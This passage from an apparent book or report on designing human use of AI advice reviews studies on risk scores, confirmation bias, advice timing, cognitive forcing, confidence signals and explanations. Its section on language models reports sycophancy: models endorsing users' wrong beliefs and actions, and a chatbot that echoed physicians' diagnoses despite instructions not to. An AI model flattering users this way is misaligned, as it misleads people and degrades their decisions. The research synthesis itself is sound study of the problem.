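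One reason was that judges systematically treated young defendants leniently. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people seem less to blame. These judges may have understood the score but disagreed with its purpose. Before counting an override as an error, a designer has to check that the system predicts what the person is trying to achieve.

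Other overrides are harder to defend. Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate score. Even a score that treats two groups alike can lead to unequal decisions if people depart from it more often for one group.

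*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether bail judges were accurate when they overrode an algorithm. Of the judges who did so, 90% did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made more use of relevant information it lacked and overreacted less to striking events. These results from real courts support Meehl's warning about broken legs. They also suggest that a court or hospital should look at each person's overrides separately, because an average would hide the few people whose overrides improve on the algorithm.

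### Confirmation bias with an AI adviser

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept and give extra weight to information that fits an existing belief. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested for it with a simulated AI symptom checker whose advice they had written beforehand. For each of eight short patient descriptions, 81 people chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and they decided again.

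People's confidence rose by an average of 0.96 points when the voice agreed with them and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed, although they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of those cases. People who kept their original diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. A human-sounding voice and a robotic one had the same effect.

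In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, the machine's agreement raised people's confidence far more, on average, than its disagreement lowered it. The researchers argue that deference can't explain this, because someone who simply deferred would react as strongly to disagreement as to agreement. The evidence is less clear than that, because people who kept their diagnosis probably trusted the adviser least, so it isn't surprising that they lost little confidence. The researchers also didn't score any answer as correct, so the experiment can't show whether the changes made people more or less accurate.

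Professionals show the same asymmetry. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study in which mental-health professionals and students were more likely to trust and accept an AI recommendation that matched their own preliminary diagnosis. They also describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which an AI estimate that matched a pathologist's own mistaken figure reinforced the mistake. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation and found that time pressure weakened it.

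Measures of over-reliance that count only changed answers miss false confirmation, because the answer stays the same. In the example of the 100 scans, the radiologist and the AI are both wrong on two. The final reading of those scans would be wrong with or without the AI, but a radiologist who sees a matching label may be less likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

### Language models that agree with the user

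A classifier that labels scans doesn't receive the radiologist's opinion, but chatbot users often state theirs in the question, and the model's answer tends to move towards it. Researchers call this sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

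Training probably explains part of this, because developers adjust models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people like agreement. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. The company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

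Agreement from a sycophantic model is weak evidence. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis, and the model agrees with 95% of correct diagnoses and 64% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its agreement should raise the doctor's confidence only to about 78%. If the model agreed with just 10% of wrong diagnoses, its agreement would justify 96% confidence. Disagreement from the sycophantic model should reduce the doctor's confidence to about 24%, because such a model rarely contradicts someone who is right. People using the symptom checker did the opposite, changing their confidence much more after agreement than after disagreement.

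Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational user can go wrong by assuming the model chooses its evidence impartially. They adapted a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two.

Suppose a user thinks these two rules equally likely, and that one in ten sets of even numbers rises by two. If the chatbot picked examples at random, each example that rose by two would multiply the odds of the narrow rule by 10, and two of them would justify 99% confidence. But if the chatbot knows the user's guess and picks examples to fit it, the examples would look the same whichever rule was true, and the user should still be at 50%. A user who becomes more confident is counting their own guess as new evidence, much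 as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment counted one shadow twice.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people work through three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
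| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users did not become much more confident, but most of them should have become less confident. People who saw random examples were about five times as likely to find the rule. The experiment had no group without a chatbot. Its design also made sycophancy unusually harmful, because the chatbot could help only through its choice of examples.

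Bo and colleagues tried a more realistic task, asking 24 students to improve two faulty machine-learning programs with help from two chatbots based on GPT-4.1. Only one chatbot had instructions to support the student's ideas. Students achieved 4.8% of the possible improvement with the agreeable chatbot and 49.3% with the other, yet 71% noticed no difference between them. Ordinary sycophancy would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers made the agreeable chatbot more sycophantic than usual and gave both chatbots notes on the student's misconceptions, which another model had prepared using the solutions.

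*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment covering a much wider range of decisions, in which an ordinary chatbot helped. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first discussed the choice with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for up to four minutes. About 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's leaning.

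Even so, the chatbot moderated people's initial leanings. Without it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made final choices about one standard deviation apart, and the conversation reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, it also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations and made people more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

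The chatbot apparently raised enough points that people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, 77% of its considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the moderating effect almost disappeared. This version also made people more certain than the ordinary one did, and it appeared to reduce their errors by less. Sycophancy therefore lost much of the model's potential benefit, though it did not leave people's choices more extreme than if they had decided alone.

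On personal and political questions, a chatbot may have fewer facts to keep it from simply agreeing with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a live experiment described in a 2025 preprint of the study, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. People who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people whose version did not simply take their side, and they were less willing to make amends. The comparison does not show whether either group would have judged better without a chatbot.

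Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Batista and Griffiths report that brief conversations with sycophantic versions of the models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard versions had no effect on attitudes.

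Users' ratings will not reliably reveal the problem. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions. It ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree. But in a separate study, 200 people who discussed policy questions with these versions rated the accuracy-first one less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version, though the average change in confidence did not differ significantly. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so users may have disliked its tone.

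People do not seem to want unlimited agreement. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the strongly sycophantic version no higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. People may return to a chatbot because they feel understood. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, in which a sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between people's inclination to consult an AI and to consult friends and family. The shift came from feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful, not from greater certainty. A chatbot might therefore be able to acknowledge a user's concerns warmly and still disagree about the facts.

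The designer of a medical chatbot can reduce its tendency to agree with the doctor by recording the doctor's diagnosis separately and sending the model only the patient's symptoms and test results. If the doctor types an opinion anyway, the software can ask the model for findings that count against it. The designer can also test for this tendency by submitting each test case twice, with opposite opinions attached. Naveed and Fain presented 1,591 personal conflicts from both sides to the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, and in a quarter of the conflicts it told both parties that they were not at fault.

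## Deciding when the advice appears

How much people rely on advice depends partly on when they see it. The Stroop experiments suggest that radiologists can't simply ignore a label that is already on the screen, so the hospital has to choose when to put it there. It has five main options.

| When the label appears | Purpose | Cost in time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with the scan | Catch problems the radiologist would miss | None, and it may save some | The radiologist accepts a wrong label or stops looking |
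| After a first judgement | Keep that judgement independent | From nothing to about 90 seconds a case in the experiments below | The radiologist defends the first judgement |
| On request | Avoid interruptions and resentment of unwanted advice | A click, plus reading the advice | A radiologist who is wrong but confident doesn't ask |
| Only when it contradicts the radiologist | Save attention for disputed cases | A second look at those cases | The radiologist takes silence as agreement |
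| Never, with a colleague settling disagreements (a silent second reader) | Keep the machine from influencing either person | A colleague's time on disputed cases | The radiologist and the machine make the same mistake |

### Anchors and commitments

A label that appears with the scan gives the radiologist an answer before they have examined the image. It can act as an anchor, like the number from the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. It can also narrow the search, because a radiologist who sees a mark on the left lung may study that spot and only glance at the right lung.

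Anchoring also wastes information. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each estimate the chance of disease with a typical error of 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 14 points. If seeing the AI's estimate first makes their errors correlate at 0.5, that rises to about 17 points, even if the radiologist is as accurate as before. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes anchoring in its model of AI use as an "anchor weight", which pulls the final judgement towards the AI's recommendation only if the person saw it before judging.

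People who judge a case before seeing the advice are committed to their judgment. To change it, they have to reopen a case they thought they had finished and admit a mistake. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even though reversing led to better results.

Seeing advice before forming an opinion can push people away from it. In the five studies in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), people who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, so fewer of their estimates ended up close to it than those of people who judged first. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Some Advice on Advice*, people who judged first were more accurate because they resisted bad advice better and didn't push back against good advice. Both groups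 did better than people who had no advice.

### Comparing the two orders

Fogliato and colleagues tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI, a set of eight image-recognition networks, gave its confidence in each finding and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray, while the other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before revealing it.

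Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The triangle seems to have influenced those who saw it immediately more than the confidence figure justified. They reported 20% of the findings that the AI gave 55 to 59% confidence, just below the threshold, but 48% of those it gave 60 to 65%. For those who judged first, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

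Showing the flag at once made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of these when they saw the flag at once and 65% when they judged first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may have looked harder for conditions that threatened the animal's life.

Judging first made the radiologists reluctant to change their minds, and they revised their diagnosis in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Overall accuracy was 90% for this group, 91% for those who saw the AI's advice at once and 94% for the AI alone, but the experiment was too small to detect a one-point difference between the groups. Judging first took no longer on average (189 seconds per image against 191). However, some radiologists took about one minute and others more than six, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference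 in time.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, a study in *Management Science*, more clearly supports judging before seeing the advice. Physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases, and received AI advice alongside the clinical information, after a first diagnosis, or not at all. Those who received it after a first diagnosis did best, and those who received none did worst. Physicians who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted them, the kind the veterinary radiologists had largely ignored.

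Two experiments with teams help explain the conflict. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that teams adopted advice more readily when it came early, which improved their predictions when the algorithm was good. But early advice also made teams put less effort into solving the problem together, so it reduced their performance when the algorithm was poor.

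The arithmetic of the 100 scans gives the same result. If the radiologist is right on 80 scans and the AI on 90, the pair gets 80 + 10*q* right, where *q* is the share of disagreements in which the radiologist follows the AI's label. If showing the label at once raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.7, the pair would get 87 right instead of 85. If the AI were right on only 70 scans, the pair would get 80 − 10*q* right, and the same change would lower the total from 75 to 73. So if order affects only how often people follow advice, showing it early helps them when the AI is more accurate than they are and harms them when it is less accurate. Judging first is better in both cases only if it also makes people better at spotting wrong advice, as it seems to have done for the physicians.

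### Everett and colleagues' trial of 70 clinicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders using a language model. They recruited 70 physicians in the United States, nearly all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions for working with doctors, is now several generations old.

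Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the chatbot and could use its analysis from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary sources such as PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

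Both groups could see a comparison of the chatbot's diagnoses with their own, including criticisms of each, and could then question the chatbot. Other physicians scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing where each one came from.

Physicians with ordinary sources alone scored an average of 75%. Those with the AI second scored 82%, those with the AI first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't show that the two orders are equally good.

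Order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on these parts, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. In the AI-second group, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12, so advice that helps on average can still lead some doctors to worse decisions.

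The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the AI-second group. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of that group's improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case. The AI also outperformed the physicians, so relying on it more should help in either order. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it provides less evidence than the trials with planted errors about what happens when the model fails.

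Physicians who judged a case before seeing the AI's advice took longer, an average of 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but the difference could have been due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the AI-second group, so excluding them made the groups less comparable.

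The trial also found that the AI could anchor on the doctor's diagnoses. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of the AI-first cases and 48% of the AI-second cases. The chatbot had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers in its own analysis, but it evidently didn't always do so. A second opinion formed after seeing the first is weaker evidence, for the same reason that agreement from a sycophantic model is.

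People make this mistake with human advisers too. In Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, people asking for a numerical estimate included their own thinking in 20 to 50% of requests. The same researchers argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025) that people who think independently first are more likely to do this, because their view is fresh in their minds. This is another reason to withhold a doctor's first judgement from the model until it has finished its own analysis.

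An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues used the same cases and found no significant benefit from an ordinary version of GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their redesign for the improvement, since the AI alone performed about as well in both trials. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so greater experience may explain part of the improvement.

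### Cognitive forcing

Asking people for their own judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes them think before they accept advice. Doctors used similar steps before AI, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of forcing with AI advice. In the first, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

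The researchers recruited 199 participants online and showed them pictures of meals. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
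|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, since people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. It also did not improve overall results. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% when they saw its suggestion at once. Forcing therefore seems to have made people somewhat more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. On the harder measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, the fall in over-reliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant.

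People found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the simpler ones. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could have been due to chance. Participants handled wrong suggestions best in the designs they trusted and liked least, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings might pick one that encourages over-reliance.

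The researchers also divided people by their need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. On questions where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, which was not a significant gain. The gains were closer on the easier measure, the share choosing the right ingredient, which rose by 21 points in the first group and 17 in the second. Forcing may have helped both groups notice an error but helped mainly the first group find the best answer.

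The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so a designer can't use this experiment to choose among them. They do take different amounts of time, however. A 30-second wait on each of 50 scans adds 25 minutes to a radiologist's day, whether or not the radiologist uses that time to think.

### Newer tests of forcing

Newer tests have been less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-assisted writing, where the user has to judge a long draft instead of a single suggestion. They gave 214 people five tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. GPT-4o had prepared a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft.

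One group answered a question about what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then gave feedback on the draft, and the researchers counted anyone who accepted a draft with an error as over-relying on the AI.

Over-reliance was lowest among people who considered the AI's assumptions and highest among those who imagined a step failing. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. According to the study's abstract, the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but the results show only that it did better than the other question.

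A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gives further reason to doubt the benefit. People who considered assumptions had 0.45 times the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. The question may have come too late, because participants had already read the draft and rated how ready it was.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports another failure, in a task closer to the radiologist's work. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among those with a low need for cognition. People with a low need for cognition also gained least in Buçinca's meal task, so they seem hardest to help in a task where mistakes can be far more serious.

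A hospital might still use forcing for a small number of cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only when it is likely to improve the decision, such as when the AI is uncertain. This would reduce the delay and annoyance, but the system would need good estimates of its own uncertainty.

### On request, on disagreement and behind the scenes

Advice on request suits people who know when they need help. *When is using AI the rational choice?* describes a user who solves the problem first and consults the AI only if unsure. This approach misses the mistakes people make confidently. Suppose a radiologist is wrong on 20 of 100 scans and feels unsure about 30, including 12 of the 20 errors. Even a perfect adviser could correct only those 12, leaving 8 errors the radiologist never asked about. People who ask for advice may also accept it uncritically. In Qazi's trial, many physicians chose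 to consult ChatGPT and then followed its planted errors.

A system that gives advice only when it disagrees with the person can catch some mistakes that people make confidently. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) studies a version in which the person decides first, and the AI then either offers a recommendation or withholds it. The system considers how likely the person is to accept the advice, because advice the person will reject has no benefit.

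Suppose the AI has a probability *p* of being right on a disputed scan, and the radiologist accepts its label with probability *a*, whether it is right or wrong. Showing the label changes the expected number of correct decisions by *a*(2*p* − 1). In the 100-scan example, the AI is right on 18 of the 26 disputed scans, or 69%. If the radiologist accepts half of its labels, each interruption adds an average of about 0.19 correct decisions. If the AI were right on only 55% of disputed scans, the gain would be 0.05, which might not justify the interruption. Below 50%, the advice would reduce the expected number of correct decisions.

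A radiologist who knows how the system works will learn that no alert means its reading matches theirs, so the absence of an alert can produce the same false confirmation as a matching label.

When the AI works as a silent second reader, nobody has to judge its advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide independently and a person approves the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human decisions, the independent arrangement was more accurate, even when the advice came with explanations, except where people did no better than chance. The paper attributes the advantage to the fact that people fail to tell correct advice from incorrect and tend to rely on advice too little.

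Suppose a second radiologist reads the 26 disputed scans without seeing either answer and gets 80% of them right. That adds about 21 correct decisions to the 72 that the first radiologist and the AI both got right, for a total of about 93, compared with the AI's 90. This takes 126 human readings, instead of the 200 needed if two radiologists read every scan.

The advantage depends on the second radiologist's skill with difficult scans. To beat the AI alone, they must be right on more than 18 of the 26 (69%). If they misread the same scans as the first radiologist, the hospital may pay for extra readings and gain nothing. Nobody reviews the 2 scans that the first radiologist and the AI both got wrong, so a hospital might also send the second radiologist a random sample of cases where the first radiologist and the AI agree.

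### Choosing the timing

The hospital can decide when to show advice based on the harm a wrong decision would do, the time available for each case and the machine's accuracy compared with its radiologists'. Accuracy matters most for the choice between showing advice at once and asking radiologists for their own judgement first, because early advice increases reliance on the machine whether or not it is accurate.

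The table gives starting points to test. The rows on judging before seeing the advice are based on experiments with conflicting results, and the others are based mostly on the arithmetic above. "Better" means clearly more accurate than the staff on the hospital's own cases, and "similar" includes a machine that is somewhat less accurate but makes different mistakes from the staff.

| Stakes | Time available | Machine's accuracy | When to show the advice |
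|---|---|---|---|
| High | Enough for a colleague to read disputed cases | Better or similar | Never to the first reader; the colleague settles disagreements |
| High | Enough for one careful reading | Similar | After a first judgement |
| High | Enough for one careful reading | Better | After a first judgement, with a fresh look at every disagreement; compare this with showing it at once |
| High | Seconds | Better | At once |
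| High | Seconds | Similar | Only as an alert for dangers the machine detects reliably |
| Low | Any | Better | At once |
| Low | Any | Similar | On request |
| Any | Any | Unknown | Not yet; record the machine's answers and compare them with the outcomes |

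## Deciding what is shown with the advice

After a hospital chooses when the radiologist sees the AI's label, it still has to decide what else to show. It could add the AI's confidence, an explanation or links to sources, word the advice cautiously or forcefully, or interrupt the radiologist with an alert. All of these take time to read, and several make people follow the advice more often without helping them notice when it is wrong.

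### What a confidence figure should mean

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The hospital can check this as it would check a doctor's confidence, by counting the right answers at each confidence level. If the AI gave 200 scans a label with 80% confidence and 130 of those labels were right, it was right only 65% of the time and is overconfident.

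A calibrated confidence figure can still be useless. In the example of the 100 scans, the AI is right on 90, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it displayed 90% beside every label, but the radiologist couldn't use that figure to find the 10 errors. In the earlier example, where the AI got 68 of its 70 high-confidence labels right and 22 of the other 30, it could display 97% for the first group and 73% for the second. These figures would also be calibrated, and the radiologist could use them to decide which labels to doubt.

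Calibration can also fail when a system is used in a new place. Suppose an AI gives calibrated probabilities of disease at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill, and a clinic where 1% are ill starts using it. Before a scan, the odds of disease are 1 to 9 at the hospital and 1 to 99 at the clinic, which is 11 times lower. If ill patients' scans look the same in both places, and so do healthy patients' scans, then a scan that indicates a 50% chance of disease at the hospital indicates odds of 1 to 11 at the clinic, or about 8%.

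People may not work out for themselves how reliable a system is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments from 2026 in which participants matched their reliance to an adviser's accuracy only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Radiologists who rarely learn how their cases turned out are in a similar position, so they need to see the system's accuracy figures on the screen.

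### Numbers, hedges and colours

People respond to an AI's stated confidence, but this doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's advice on factual claims more often when its stated certainty was high. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that seeing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust its predictions of strangers' incomes, but did not make their final answers more accurate. They suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks, because recognising a doubtful prediction isn't enough to make a better one.

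*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment, also led by Marusich, in which information about a classifier's uncertainty improved people's decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared probabilities with explanations. In one task, people who saw probabilities rejected the most wrong predictions and people who saw a language model's explanations rejected the fewest, but the differences could have been due to chance. In another task, explanations did best.

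A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Words are less precise than numbers. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers of climate reports took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the reports' definition of 90% or more.

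Colours are quick to read, but they turn a continuous scale into steps, so a small difference in confidence can have a large effect, as it did with the red triangle in Fogliato's experiment.

### A trial of colour-coded confidence

The best evidence that confidence signals can protect professionals comes from a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, a follow-up to their earlier trial with planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

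The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a rating of each recommendation. Each rating was a number and a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial registration by Qazi and colleagues, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produce a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average determines the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would give a red light because they average about 82%, while ratings of 98%, 99% and 100% would give an orange one. Green requires a 100% rating from all three models, so many correct recommendations would probably get an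 orange light.

Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing each physician's group. The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *P* = 0.016). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on each. In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points overall, so the signals may recover a good part of the loss. But the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

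The overall score does not show whether the lights also discouraged physicians from accepting good advice. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the accuracy reminder from that of the coloured lights, because the same group received both.

The conditions also favoured the signals. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and warnings are most useful when errors are common. The planted errors may also have been easy for the rating models to detect, because they contradicted what ChatGPT would otherwise have recommended. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, which it is more likely to repeat. A hospital should test the lights on errors the system has actually made.

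A designer can describe the kinds of case on which the system tends to fail, instead of rating each case. In an experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Ángel Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people such descriptions for an AI that detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions helped people notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

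### Explanations and the cost of checking

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explaining an AI's advice improves people's decisions. The tasks included judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law school admission test, and the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, though many designers had expected them to help people notice the AI's errors by revealing bad reasoning.

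One reason may be that an explanation gives the case for an answer but not the case against it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) also cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues replied in 2023 that explanations can help when checking an answer takes less effort than working it out. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. They ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes, where following a proposed route was much easier than finding one, but not in easy mazes. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to understand and how much people could earn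 by being right.

Suppose a radiologist takes four minutes to read a scan alone. If the AI adds a paragraph about tissue texture that takes three minutes to check, the radiologist gains little by checking it and may just accept the label. An arrow pointing to a suspicious spot might take 20 seconds to check. But the AI has nothing to point to when it labels a scan "normal", so the radiologist has to read the whole scan to check that label. Arrows like this should therefore help radiologists catch the AI's false alarms more than its missed tumours.

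### Advice broken down by type of evidence

Mishra and colleagues tested whether people could find an AI's errors more easily if they saw how it had judged each kind of evidence. They asked 240 people with experience of used cars to decide whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone and from the two together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some people also saw the two separate assessments, an explanation or both.

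| What people saw | Right advice they followed | Wrong advice they rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All of these | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People got more answers right as the screen showed more, because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. All four groups would still have done better by copying the AI's verdict every time.

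Seeing the separate assessments changed people's behaviour only when the assessments agreed with each other. When they did, people followed right advice 80% of the time instead of 71%, but rejected wrong advice only 25% of the time instead of 38%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the verdict was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, and agreement was therefore no reason to trust it more.

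Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both. People who took agreement between the assessments as confirmation made an error like that of the radiologists who counted one shadow twice. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict implies about the system's reliability. That would help only if conflicts predict that system's errors, which a hospital can check in its own records.

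### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

Explanations can also warn people about a system's bias towards particular groups. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole to offenders whose profiles came from American court data. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations from a simulated AI, and 32 with recommendations and a chart. The chart showed how far the AI's errors favoured one ethnic group and which facts about the offenders contributed to the bias. The researchers designed the recommendations to be right only half the time.

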